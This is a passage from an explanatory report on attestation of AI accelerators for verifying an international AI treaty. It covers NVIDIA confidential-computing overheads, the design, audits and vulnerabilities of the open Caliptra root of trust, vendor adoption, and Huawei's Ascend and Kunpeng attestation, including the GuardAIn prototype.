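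The switch reports may also arrive by a different route from the GPU reports. A GPU's report normally comes through the driver in the customer's virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's switch-tray documentation, a management controller on the tray collects the switch measurements and provides them over a dedicated network connection to users who can log in. An inspector with valid reports from both would still need to establish that they came from the same rack.

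NVIDIA's engineers regard this as unfinished. The abstract for their June 2026 CC Summit talk lists, among the challenges they have encountered, binding separate components into one trusted system to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, the operator forwards the verifier's request to an approved device elsewhere and returns that device's answer. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces one component with another. Both attacks use genuine chips with genuine keys, so checking certificates more carefully does not stop them.

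### What does confidential computing cost?

Yin and Wang compared the same B300 tests with confidential computing off and on.

| Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,573.70 TFLOPS | 1,569.81 TFLOPS | −0.2% |
| CPU-to-GPU transfer by one program | 55.48 GB/s | 11.26 GB/s | −79.7% |
| Serving GPT-OSS-120B at a fixed, low request rate | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
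| Serving Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| Serving Gemma-4-26B | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |

Matrix multiplication, the core operation in AI, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The GPU protects its main memory by blocking access rather than encrypting the contents, so work that stays on the chip is almost unaffected. The slowdown comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Each transfer has to pass through encryption and a shared buffer, and transfers that would normally overlap run one at a time. Model serving, which involves many small transfers, ran roughly 13–27% slower unless the GPU had few requests to answer. These figures come from single runs during limited access to the hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

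Much of the serving loss is avoidable. The serving program vLLM is set by default to overlap transfers with other work, which wastes effort when the transfers cannot overlap. Turning off that setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of Yin and Wang's tests. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0–7.5% on B300s with modified serving software and a larger Qwen model. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid found losses of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard configurations. The three sets of results are compatible, since the studies used different models and tuned their software to different degrees.

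The performance loss is harder to reduce for training. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% when they trained on eight GPUs, and attributed all of it to encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. Training one model on several GPUs requires that traffic, so better scheduling removes less of the loss. On a cluster that costs billions of dollars, a tenth of the training capacity is a substantial loss to accept for evidence that the owner may not otherwise need.

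The network between servers may be a bigger obstacle than the measured slowdown. Large clusters commonly use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data directly with a GPU's memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Without it, data bound for another server must first pass through the CPU's memory, over the connection that lost four-fifths of its speed in Yin and Wang's test. Neither their study nor Asad and Grunseid's measured training across several servers, so the slowdown for a cluster of the size a treaty would cover is unknown.

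## What is Caliptra, and what does it attest?

Caliptra is a root of trust with published hardware code and firmware. It is a block that a company, known as the integrator, can build into a larger chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or a storage controller. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but its GPUs run closed firmware, which is one reason an inspecting state might hesitate to rely on their reports.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in October 2022 at a summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware. OCP noted in its announcement that the security properties of roots of trust had been inconsistent across the industry. Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, presented Caliptra as a source of easily verifiable attestation for confidential computing.

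The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open-source hardware, hosts Caliptra's code under the Apache 2.0 license. According to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra*, anyone can build the block into a chip, attend meetings or contribute code after signing a free agreement. But only the four founding companies, all American, sit on the technical committee, which settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the Caliptra trademark. A Chinese chip maker could use the code but would have no vote on changes to it.

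### The parts

Caliptra has its own small RISC-V processor, isolated from the rest of the chip, which boots from read-only memory (ROM). Cryptographic engines compute hashes and signatures, using keys from a vault that the firmware cannot read. Fuses hold an encrypted seed for the device secret, along with hashes of the public keys that Caliptra uses to check its firmware. The rest of the chip sends commands through a 128 KiB buffer called the mailbox. Caliptra stores measurements in 32 registers, each the size of one SHA-384 hash.

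In *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance expects the block to cover less than one square millimeter of a large chip. In the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) counts about 1.64 million logic gates in the full subsystem, 62% of them in the cryptographic engines and key storage.

### From power-on to a signed report

Caliptra can run in what the specification calls passive mode, the only mode in version 1.x. It then boots as follows.

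1. At power-on, Caliptra and the surrounding chip each start from their own ROM. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the device secret, derives the first identity key from it and clears the secret.
2. The surrounding chip's ROM fetches Caliptra's firmware and passes it through the mailbox.
3. Caliptra's ROM compares the signing keys with the hashes in the fuses, then checks the signatures and the firmware's version number. It measures Caliptra's First Mutable Code (FMC) and starts it.
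4. The FMC measures the runtime firmware, which provides Caliptra's services, and starts it.
5. The surrounding chip boots its own firmware in stages. Each stage hashes the next and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it.
6. When a verifier sends a nonce, software on the chip passes it to Caliptra, which signs it with a key whose certificate lists the measurements.

Before the runtime firmware starts, Caliptra's ROM can store only eight measurements from the surrounding chip. If the chip sends more, the integrator must disable attestation until the next cold reset, a restart that clears Caliptra's state.

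Caliptra uses the DICE method to derive a chain of keys, one for each layer.

| Key | What determines it | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | Device secret | Chip maker's key |
| LDevID | The above, plus random data the owner can add | IDevID |
| AliasFMC | The above, plus the FMC's hash, security settings and the hash of the owner's key | LDevID |
| AliasRT | The above, plus the runtime firmware's hash | AliasFMC |
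| Leaf key | The above, plus measurements of the rest of the chip | AliasRT |

The IDevID is Caliptra's device identity key. A verifier starts with the chip maker's certificate for it and works down the table, comparing the measurements in each certificate with reference values. Caliptra lets software use the leaf key only while the measurements in its certificate are current, so a signed nonce shows that those measurements are current. The hardware clears the secrets before unlocking the debug port, so an unlocked chip can no longer sign with its normal identity.

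The LDevID protects against someone who copied the device secret before delivery. The owner can program up to two 16-byte random values into fuses, and the chip then derives a new LDevID that nobody can reproduce from the device secret alone. Inspectors could watch the owner do this and record the new key when they register a chip, so that a secret copied at the factory would not be enough to forge that chip's reports. But they would still have to trust the integrator's circuits that program the fuses.

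Caliptra can also replace its runtime firmware without a restart. Some registers therefore hold the current measurement, while others accumulate a history. With each update, a history register R takes in the new measurement m:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here ‖ means joining the two values before hashing. Suppose firmware version B has a serious flaw. A chip updated from A to B to C ends up with a different value from one updated directly from A to C, even though both now run C. The operator supplies a log of the updates, and the verifier recomputes the hashes to check that nobody removed an entry. But a cold boot starts a new history, so inspectors who visited once a month would learn nothing about versions that ran before the last cold boot.

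### From a core to a subsystem

The project's roadmap dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware code for 2.1 in October 2025. Version 2.x keeps passive mode and adds a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra controls more of the boot process. The subsystem includes a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the integrator's firmware.

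| | 1.x core | 2.x in subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Loading Caliptra's firmware | Surrounding chip passes it through the mailbox | Caliptra's ROM collects it from a streaming interface |
| Other firmware on the chip | The chip checks it and sends hashes to Caliptra | Caliptra checks it against a signed list |
| Signatures on Caliptra's firmware | ECDSA, with LMS as an option | ECDSA, plus LMS or ML-DSA |
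| Signatures on identity certificates | ECDSA | ECDSA and ML-DSA |
| Recovery from damaged firmware | Left to another component | Included |

A management controller on the circuit board uses the streaming interface to send Caliptra's firmware, then the signed list of approved hashes, then the MCU's firmware. Caliptra checks each before using it. If the stored firmware is damaged, the controller can send a good copy the same way.

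ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. LMS and ML-DSA are signature schemes designed to withstand one. This matters for a long treaty because Caliptra's identity certificates, like NVIDIA's, are valid until the end of the year 9999, and someone who could forge ECDSA signatures could fake reports from chips that had only ECDSA certificates. Caliptra 2.1 adds ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on encryption keys.

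### What Caliptra can and cannot observe

Caliptra measures its own firmware directly. In passive mode, it learns about the rest of the chip's firmware only from the hashes it receives.

Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to review an early version of Caliptra. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) points out that Caliptra cannot measure the code that loads its firmware in this mode, and concludes that this loader, not Caliptra, is the chip's root of measurement. A malicious loader could start one piece of firmware and send Caliptra the hash of another, and every signature in the resulting report would still be valid. The specification lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat but leaves the countermeasure entry blank.

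Subsystem mode reduces this problem because Caliptra itself hashes the MCU's firmware and lets it run only if the hash is on the signed list. But the MCU first runs ROM code that the integrator can customize, and this code sets up the fuse controller and brings Caliptra out of reset. The integrator must build the circuits that prevent firmware elsewhere on the chip from running before Caliptra approves it.

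Caliptra does not observe the accelerator's computations in either mode. The specification limits it to services for powering on a system or starting a task, and keeps it out of the chip's data path. A Caliptra report, like an NVIDIA report, would therefore be the same whichever model the chip had trained. Caliptra could sign a record of the training if other firmware produced one, but could not check whether the record was true.

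### Does publishing the code create trust?

Bryankel argues that openness lets others independently verify the hardware's security claims. The project publishes its test benches and coverage results with each release, and outside firms carry out formal verification. An inspecting state would not have to accept these results on trust, because its own engineers could examine the same code.

The inspecting state might also be able to calculate some reference values itself, whereas for an NVIDIA GPU it must accept NVIDIA's. CHIPS Alliance intends integrators to use the published code without modification, and each firmware image includes an identifier for its source version. If compiling the same source always produces the same file, anyone could compile that version and compare its hash with the one in the attestation report. However, this would work only for Caliptra's own firmware. The firmware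 that manages the accelerator can remain closed, and a hash of it from an open root of trust does not make it easier to examine.

The published documents are also incomplete. The 2.1 specification is marked version 0.1 and contains notes about missing sections. According to one note, the security impact of an optional early boot step is still being analyzed.

### What reviewers have found

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers Caliptra version 0.9. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. They consulted the hardware code when necessary, but it was not formally in scope. Kisliakov and colleagues reported 26 findings, two of them high-risk. One would have let a malicious surrounding chip interfere with a shared hashing engine, so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but ran a malicious one. The other could have produced an attestation response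 whose certificate did not match the key that signed it. The Caliptra team fixed 25 findings and accepted the risk of the remaining one, which was minor.

The consultants praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. But the firmware contained hundreds of blocks of code that bypass some of Rust's checks, too many for them to review in the time available. The project has since listed its hardware code, ROM and firmware as audited under OCP's security review program.

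In a larger search, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, gave AI agents a description of each project's security rules and had them look for violations and write tests to demonstrate them. Caliptra's maintainers confirmed nine findings in the MCU's code and 37 in the runtime firmware, though the 37 may include the same bug more than once across runs.

The researchers also searched the project's change history and identified 34 security bugs in the March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware that the maintainers had fixed by late October. Five had entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities. The total includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only in combination with another attack. Experts disagreed about what should count, and when two maintainers labeled the same 56 findings from the agents' scans, one called 15 of them false alarms and the other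 32. The agents' best run found 17 of the 34 known bugs, so a clean scan would not show that the code was free of flaws.

One of the five public vulnerabilities undermines attestation. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* describes a flaw in the ROM's update process that lets an attacker change firmware after Caliptra verifies it but before it loads. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835*, the attestation report would still show the hash of the original firmware. The flaw affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 in subsystem mode, and a firmware update cannot rewrite the ROM in a finished chip. In one run, the AI agents found this flaw but dismissed it in their final review.

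To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs compromised MCU firmware that can reach unprotected memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* records a separate bug that let someone bypass Caliptra's check of MCU firmware during a live update, which might have allowed an attacker to install such firmware. Under a treaty, an attacker might not need a second bug, because a chip maker working with its government could sign malicious MCU firmware itself.

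Other researchers have examined Adams Bridge, Caliptra's post-quantum engine, for side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as power consumption. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) describes a design that masks secret values with random data in only the first stage of one calculation. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) cites a power-analysis experiment by Karabulut and Azarderakhsh on the engine's initial release, and a code review by Saarinen that also found only partial masking. An accelerator's owner has the physical access that power-analysis attacks require.

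These results partly support openness, because outsiders could find the flaws without the integrators' permission, whereas researchers studying the H100 had to infer much of its design from traffic and patents. But earlier reviewers had missed each of these flaws, and the published code describes only part of the finished chip.

### What the integrator supplies

The integrator provides the memory, the fuses, the source of random noise, and the signals that indicate to Caliptra whether debugging is on. The specification does not cover factory integration, physical countermeasures, or testing after manufacture.

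Caliptra 2.x can generate the seed for its device secret inside the chip, but the factory may instead generate the seed elsewhere and write it into the fuses. CHIPS Alliance warns integrators to consider whether factory equipment could leak the secret or give the same one to several chips. The required certificate fields do not record which method the factory used, so a verifier could not tell from those fields whether a copy of the secret might exist.

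The wiring around the block can also change the severity of a bug. In runtime firmware 2.1.0, some commands accepted memory addresses without checking them. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* classifies the flaw as a way to make the chip unavailable, and calls any further impact "integration-specific". Two chips running identical Caliptra code could therefore face different risks from the same bug, depending on which memory the block can reach.

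The trademark gives the project some control over integrators. According to Keysight's *Caliptra™️Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a product must pass an audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance also requires makers that use the trademark for the subsystem to leave its main hardware components unchanged. Auditors should catch careless integration and unauthorized modifications in the designs they examine. A passed audit is weaker evidence about a maker that works with its government, because the maker could submit one design and manufacture another.

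## Which AMD, Google and Microsoft accelerators use Caliptra?

AMD, Google and Microsoft all helped found Caliptra, but named AI accelerators that contain it are hard to find. No vendor had announced Caliptra in an individual product line by December 2025, according to *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (Menting, 2025), an analysis for the market research firm ABI Research. Menting expected adoption to speed up in 2026.

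A company described as adopting Caliptra may have helped found the project, said it intends to use the block, announced it for a particular chip, or shipped that chip. Even a shipped block is of little use to an inspecting state unless someone outside the company can obtain a signed report from it and check the contents.

### Why the cloud companies want a common block

A cloud server contains a CPU, accelerators, network cards, storage controllers and a management controller, often from different suppliers. A Hot Chips (2023) presentation on Caliptra shows a server whose parts have different roots of trust or none, although all of them must work with Microsoft's attestation service. It calls this variety a "massive drain" on operations. With a common root-of-trust block, an operator could use one set of tools for all these chips and focus its security testing on one design.

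Menting adds a commercial motive. Customers increasingly want confidential computing, and chip makers often charge a premium for the hardware features behind it. The cloud companies want more control over those features, but designing their own proprietary blocks would be expensive and cause friction with their suppliers.

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis (2022) reported in *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips* that Microsoft and Google had wanted different roots of trust in their own and their partners' chips, and that AMD wanted to bring the two together. After talking to engineers on the project, SemiAnalysis expected both cloud companies to require Caliptra in all the compute, networking, memory and storage controller chips they bought for their data centers. Both aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. These were engineers'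 expectations, and neither company had published such a purchasing rule.

### Commitments without product names

CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra 2.0 specification of July 2025 calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's "server silicon". An intercept is a product generation that a new component is due to join, so this is a stated intention. It may not cover AMD's GPUs, because the same passage describes AMD as one of the two key CPU vendors, which suggests that "server silicon" means its EPYC server CPUs. The specification also makes CPUs the top priority and lists accelerators among "other examples".

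Three months later, Microsoft's Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" but named no chips. In some of the most visible work, Microsoft and Google worked with the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm on a system for managing the keys in self-encrypting drives, and built it into Caliptra 2.1. Axiado, which makes a server-control chip, describes Caliptra as a key component of that chip's trusted core. Menting counts the chip makers Marvell and Nuvoton as implied adopters. Caliptra may well have reached storage and server-control chips before accelerators, but there is little public evidence for those chips either.

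### AMD Instinct

AMD (2026) launched the Instinct MI400 series of data-center GPUs in July 2026 and advertised its "advanced security". According to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*, the MI455X, the model for large AI clusters, has a silicon root of trust, support for SPDM, and a trusted execution environment with trusted I/O. Trusted I/O lets a confidential virtual machine check a device before giving it direct access to protected memory.

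Caliptra could supply part of this, since one of its intended uses is signing SPDM responses for the surrounding chip. But AMD's GPUs already have a proprietary security processor that checks firmware and loads it onto the chip's other processors. AMD could have extended that processor instead, so the feature list doesn't show whether AMD used Caliptra.

Support for SPDM also doesn't show whether customers can request a report or get what they need to check it. AMD's record is clearer for CPUs, since its EPYC processors already sign reports about confidential virtual machines, and Google uses them in its own private AI service.

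### Google's TPUs

Google has come closest to confirming that an accelerator contains Caliptra. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists Caliptra as a component of the company's server security and says it helps build trust in firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but does not name a TPU generation. Google presents this as a description of its systems in September 2024. Caliptra 1.0 was then only seven months old, so few of the chips in use are likely to have contained it.

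The same architecture includes Titan, a separate security chip on the server's circuit board. Titan sits between the flash memory that stores boot firmware and the processors that load it. It gives the machine a cryptographic identity and can block firmware that Google has revoked. Google also wants a root of trust inside the processor package because someone with access to the board could tamper with the slow connection that an external chip monitors.

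Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has a root of trust on the chip. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, describe an "integrated root-of-trust (iROT) controller" that supports secure boot and secure debugging. The chip also supports two features of PCIe, the standard connection between a host and its devices, through which a host can request certificates and measurements using SPDM. The Ironwood slides do not mention Caliptra. The Caliptra specification uses almost the same abbreviation, iRoT, for an internal root of trust, but the term is generic.

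In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which combines the existing TPU 8t chip with AMD EPYC host CPUs. AMD describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the protection on the AMD side checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before allowing it into protected memory, so the TPU must have some way to prove both. But Google had not published key security details, and according to its documentation, customers still could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. For now, customer attestation on the 8tx is an announced feature that outsiders cannot examine.

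Google has a growing reason to publish more. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, reports that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom can now install TPUs in their own data centers. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to do this with the 8tx. If a company's model runs on a TPU in someone else's building, Google's physical security no longer protects it, and the company will want evidence from the chip.

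Customers who need such evidence on Google Cloud today can use NVIDIA GPUs. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes a customer who chose Google's confidential machines because both the CPU and the GPU provide hardware-signed attestation. It also reports that Apple is extending its private AI service to Google Cloud, using Intel CPUs, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip.

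### Attested TPUs in Private AI Compute

Google attests TPU servers for its own use. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on sensitive data from users' phones. Google promises that nobody but the user, not even Google, can see the data. The service uses what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, on which administrators cannot open a command line.

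The check works roughly as follows.

1. A TPU server boots and produces evidence about its software, from the first changeable code up to the operating system. A hardware root of trust based on Titan anchors this evidence.
2. Google's internal systems compare the evidence with internal reference values.
3. If the values match, the server receives credentials that the service's other servers will accept.
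4. The user's phone connects to a front-end server that has passed a similar check, and the front-end server passes the request on through other approved servers to the TPU.

The phone never checks the TPU server's evidence. It relies on the front-end server, which relies on Google's internal checks of everything behind it. Before using the service's application programs, Google publishes their hashes in a public ledger. This commits Google to particular programs without revealing what they do. At the launch in November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

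It is unclear whether these servers contain Caliptra. Google states that it extended its Titanium architecture to TPU hardware with Trillium, the sixth generation, and the 2024 description of Titanium includes Caliptra. This suggests that Trillium may contain Caliptra, but in its account of Private AI Compute, Google names only Titan as the basis for attestation.

Google hired NCC Group, which had earlier reviewed Caliptra, to audit the service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit. They spent 21 of those person-days reviewing the overall architecture, including the TPU platform. The detailed reviews that followed covered other components, such as the encrypted connections, the front-end server and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The audit is therefore better evidence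 about the service's design than about the TPU's hardware or firmware.

Some of the findings concerned attestation. One function in the library that sets up encrypted sessions would report success even if it had received no successful attestation result. The auditors did not expect this to happen in normal use, but advised Google to make the function fail instead.

They mainly concluded that the service protects users well against rogue employees but not against Google as a whole. Borg Prime, the system that schedules work across Google's servers, also determines which servers count as genuine. Google could make it approve a modified server that copied users' data. Anderson and colleagues add that the TPU has to process data unencrypted, so its designer could always build in a hidden way to extract that data. They know of no practical way around this, because computing on encrypted data is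 far too slow for modern AI models. They consider the remaining trust in Google unavoidable. A phone user may accept that, but a state inspecting TPUs in the United States would be relying on the American company whose chips it was inspecting.

### Microsoft's Maia

The technical profile *Maia 200* describes Microsoft's second-generation accelerator as a chip for running trained models in Azure, the company's cloud. Microsoft has said it intends to use Caliptra in its own chips, which could include Maia, but its main descriptions of Azure's hardware security do not confirm that Maia uses it.

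*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) presents Caliptra as one of five building blocks. The slides also state that Microsoft is putting the Azure Integrated HSM, a separate chip that guards customers' cryptographic keys, in every new Azure server in 2025. Kelly's list of confidential computing products includes virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs but none with Maia.

Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes a firmware ledger whose entries nobody can alter. Together with Caliptra and outside audits, the ledger is meant to let others check which firmware Microsoft has authorized. If Maia used this system and accepted only firmware in the ledger, Microsoft would find it harder to sign a special version in secret. But this document does not mention Maia either. Both documents date from 2025, so they cannot show what newer Maia chips contain.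 They give Maia customers general assurances about Microsoft's hardware but describe no way to obtain a signed report.

| Product | Security block | Caliptra status | What a customer can obtain | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI455X | Root of trust of unidentified design | Unconfirmed; AMD intends to use it in server chips | SPDM support listed; customer access unclear | Jon Peddie Research, 2026 |
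| Google Trillium, in Private AI Compute | Titan-based root of trust | Possible, but not stated | Hashes of programs; Google checks the reports | Google, 2025 |
| Google Ironwood | Integrated root of trust of unidentified design | Unconfirmed | Hardware support for measurements; customer access unclear | Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025 |
| Google TPU 8tx | Details unpublished | Unconfirmed | Confidential computing announced | TechRadar, 2026 |
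| Microsoft Maia | Not identified | Unconfirmed; Microsoft intends to use it in its own chips | Company assurance | Microsoft, 2025 |
| NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA's proprietary blocks | Founder; no product announced | Signed reports and published reference values | Menting, 2025, for the first two entries |

### NVIDIA and the power of large buyers

NVIDIA is a founder of Caliptra, but there is no clear public evidence that any of its GPUs use it. Menting notes that the company has a proprietary root of trust for each chip family and wants to remain able to use either that or Caliptra. The accelerators with the best-documented customer attestation are therefore not known to use the open design.

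Purchasing rules could change this. If Microsoft and Google insisted on Caliptra, a chip maker that wanted to sell to them would have a strong reason to include it. It would probably sell the same design to other customers, because a second version of a large chip is expensive. Menting expects security suppliers to "fall in line" with what the cloud companies want.

This power seems to have limits, since Microsoft and Google both rent out NVIDIA GPUs that rely on NVIDIA's own root of trust. The requirement that engineers described in 2022 may never have taken effect, may apply only to later designs, or may exempt a supplier that neither company can do without. Public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

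Large buyers may find it easier to standardize how chips identify themselves. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a proposal, presented by engineers from Google and AMD, that would let data-center operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. The device would create a new key pair and sign a request tying that pair to its existing identity and measurements. Caliptra's developers are expected to adopt the method, but chips with other roots of trust could also use it. An inspecting state could then issue its own certificates to registered accelerators from several makers. It would still depend on each maker's original certificate when it first registered a chip, and Chinese companies that do not sell to Microsoft or Google would have little commercial reason to take part.

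## What can Huawei's Ascend accelerators attest?

An AI agreement that covered Chinese data centers would have to deal with Huawei's Ascend accelerators as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. Huawei advertises a root of trust, secure boot and remote attestation for Ascend, but its main security white paper leaves out much of what a verifier would need. Huawei researchers have also built a prototype that checks the individual tasks in an AI job before an Ascend chip runs them, which is closer to what a treaty would need than checking firmware alone.

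### What Huawei documents for its products

Huawei's *Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper* (2025) states that Ascend NPUs have built-in hardware roots of trust, which support secure boot and DICE, the scheme that ties a chip's keys to the firmware it boots. The white paper does not specify which firmware the chip measures, which signature scheme it uses, or how each chip gets its device secret.

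More detail is available for an older chip, the Ascend 910A, because Huawei's researchers used it for their prototype. *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025) describes a key that the manufacturer programs into fuses on the chip and that nobody can read out afterwards. As with other factory-installed keys, someone could have kept a copy. At start-up, the chip's control CPU checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware.

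Huawei also signs the software that customers install. Customers can use a tool called Ascend Cert to check the signatures on software packages and update the list of revoked certificates, according to Ascend's *Overview* of the tool. Checking signatures protects a customer from a corrupted download, but gives an outsider no evidence about what a chip later loaded.

One of the white paper's two passages on attestation of the accelerator describes application measurement, which continuously checks important files, access-control rules and the NPU's running status. This could reveal changes that a boot record would miss, but Huawei does not define "running status" or say how often the checks occur.

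The other passage describes NPU TEE, Huawei's form of confidential computing for the accelerator. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area for code and data. An added hardware component keeps the host and its administrators out of the NPU's private memory, and the chip clears that memory before another customer uses it. The NPU can also produce a measurement report containing its identity and security status. NVIDIA's reports contain similar information, but the white paper doesn't give the format of Huawei's report, list its measurements or include a sample.

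Huawei's white paper describes these features in the present tense but does not name an Ascend model that has them. Huawei also warns that some or all of the features described may not be part of what a customer has bought. The paper is therefore evidence that Huawei has designed attestation for Ascend, but it does not show which chips in a given data center could produce an attestation report.

The evidence is more specific for the Atlas 350, a card from the Ascend 950 generation. *Interface List*, part of the card's software documentation, includes functions named `dcmiv2_get_attest_evidence` and `dcmiv2_get_attest_cert`. The names suggest that software on the host can request attestation evidence and a certificate from the card. Another function, `dcmiv2_revoke_device_sec_key`, appears to revoke a security key on the card. If that key signs the attestation evidence, whoever manages the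 server might be able to stop the card from attesting. The list does not specify what the evidence contains, who certifies the signing key or whether the request can include a nonce.

Huawei's main example of these features is Celia, its personal assistant. When a request is too demanding for the user's phone, Celia sends it to a model in Huawei's cloud. Huawei says the model runs in the Ascend confidential computing domain, where administrators cannot read it. To receive the request, the cloud server must pass attestation based on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component for computers. Huawei does not say whether the evidence the phone relies on also includes a report from the NPU.

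### Attaching an Ascend card to a Kunpeng virtual machine

Huawei explains attestation more fully for Kunpeng, its line of server CPUs. According to Kunpeng's *Measurement Startup*, the root of trust is the CPU's hardware security module (HSM), a protected block for keys and cryptographic operations. As the machine starts, it measures the firmware responsible for confidential computing and stores the result in the HSM's memory. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the system also measures its kernel and start-up settings. It then packages both sets of measurements into one token for a remote verifier.

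Kunpeng's developer glossary, *术语及缩略语* ("Terms and Abbreviations"), describes the keys used for attestation reports in a related Kunpeng system. An attestation key signs each report, an identity key signs the attestation key, and an attestation service issues the attestation keys. The glossary does not identify who runs the service.

These reports cover the CPU and the virtual machine. The virtual machine also needs a protected connection to any Ascend card it uses. Huawei's method, Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA), works roughly as follows.

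1. Security software on the CPU, isolated from the host's operating system, creates the confidential virtual machine and controls its memory.
2. The CPU's system memory management unit (SMMU), which controls the memory addresses that devices can reach, sets up a separate address table for the card. Ordinary host software cannot change this table.
3. A block in the Kunpeng chip called PCI Protection Control allows only the confidential virtual machine to exchange data with the card.
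4. The virtual machine operates the card with its usual driver.

CoDA works even if the card does not support confidential computing, since the card does not have to authenticate itself or encrypt its traffic. This is convenient for a cloud company with older hardware, but it weakens the evidence. A Kunpeng token could show that the right software had started in the virtual machine without showing whether the attached card was a genuine Ascend or what firmware it was running.

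The security of the cable or circuit-board connection is also unclear. Huawei describes CoDA as encrypting the path from the CPU side, but doesn't explain how a card with no support for encryption would read the data. If the protection consists only of access rules inside the CPU, it would not stop someone from tapping the connection, which the inspected state could do in its own building.

Huawei offers a fuller arrangement for cards with NPU TEE. Its Ascend and Kunpeng platform has a root of trust on each side, attests the software on both, and extends a security protocol over the connection between them. Huawei also lists "task-level zero-trust verification" as a feature. This might resemble the task checks in the research prototype, but the white paper does not explain the phrase. It also reports no performance results for an attached Ascend card; its CoDA figures come from storage drives.

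For clusters, Huawei proposes a communication system called Unisec, in which only chips and servers that have passed measurement can join a "trusted group" and receive its keys. If Huawei attested the membership of each group, an inspecting state could learn which accelerators were working together, which NVIDIA's separate GPU reports do not show. As future work, Huawei also plans a single attestation for a whole group of CPUs and accelerators, with measurements spread over several roots of trust.

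### GuardAIn: trusting the accelerator but not the host

Four researchers developed the research design at Huawei's research center in Zurich and published it first as *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) and later as GuardAIn. NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a confidential virtual machine on the host, so users must trust the CPU as well as the GPU. GuardAIn users need to trust only the NPU, and the host's operating system, drivers and administrators can all be malicious.

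The design involves three parties that do not trust one another: a cloud provider that owns the machines, a model provider that wants to keep its model secret, and a data provider that wants to keep its inputs secret. The treaty test that Baker and colleagues propose has a similar structure, in which one state supplies a secret model and the other supplies secret questions.

Each session starts with new keys. The HSM on the NPU derives temporary keys from the fused root key and the firmware measurement. The NPU uses these keys to carry out a separate authenticated key exchange with each provider, and sends its signed firmware version so that the provider can detect old or altered firmware. The exchanges produce a key K_M shared with the model provider and a key K_D shared with the data provider. Each provider encrypts its material before it reaches the host.

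The NPU has to decrypt the model to run it, and the host can normally read the NPU's memory. GuardAIn therefore takes that access away for the duration of the job:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and data to the NPU and sends the command to execute.
2. The NPU's task scheduler tells its memory manager to remove the host's access to the relevant memory.
3. Once the memory manager confirms this, the NPU checks the tasks and decrypts the model and data. If the host interrupts the process, the confirmation never arrives and decryption does not start.
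4. The NPU runs the model and encrypts the output with K_D.
5. It erases the input, then restores the host's access so that the host can collect the encrypted output.

The memory manager also rejects any request to place the output in memory already in use. Otherwise the host could make the output overlap with the model, and the data provider would receive part of the model with its results.

### Checking the tasks

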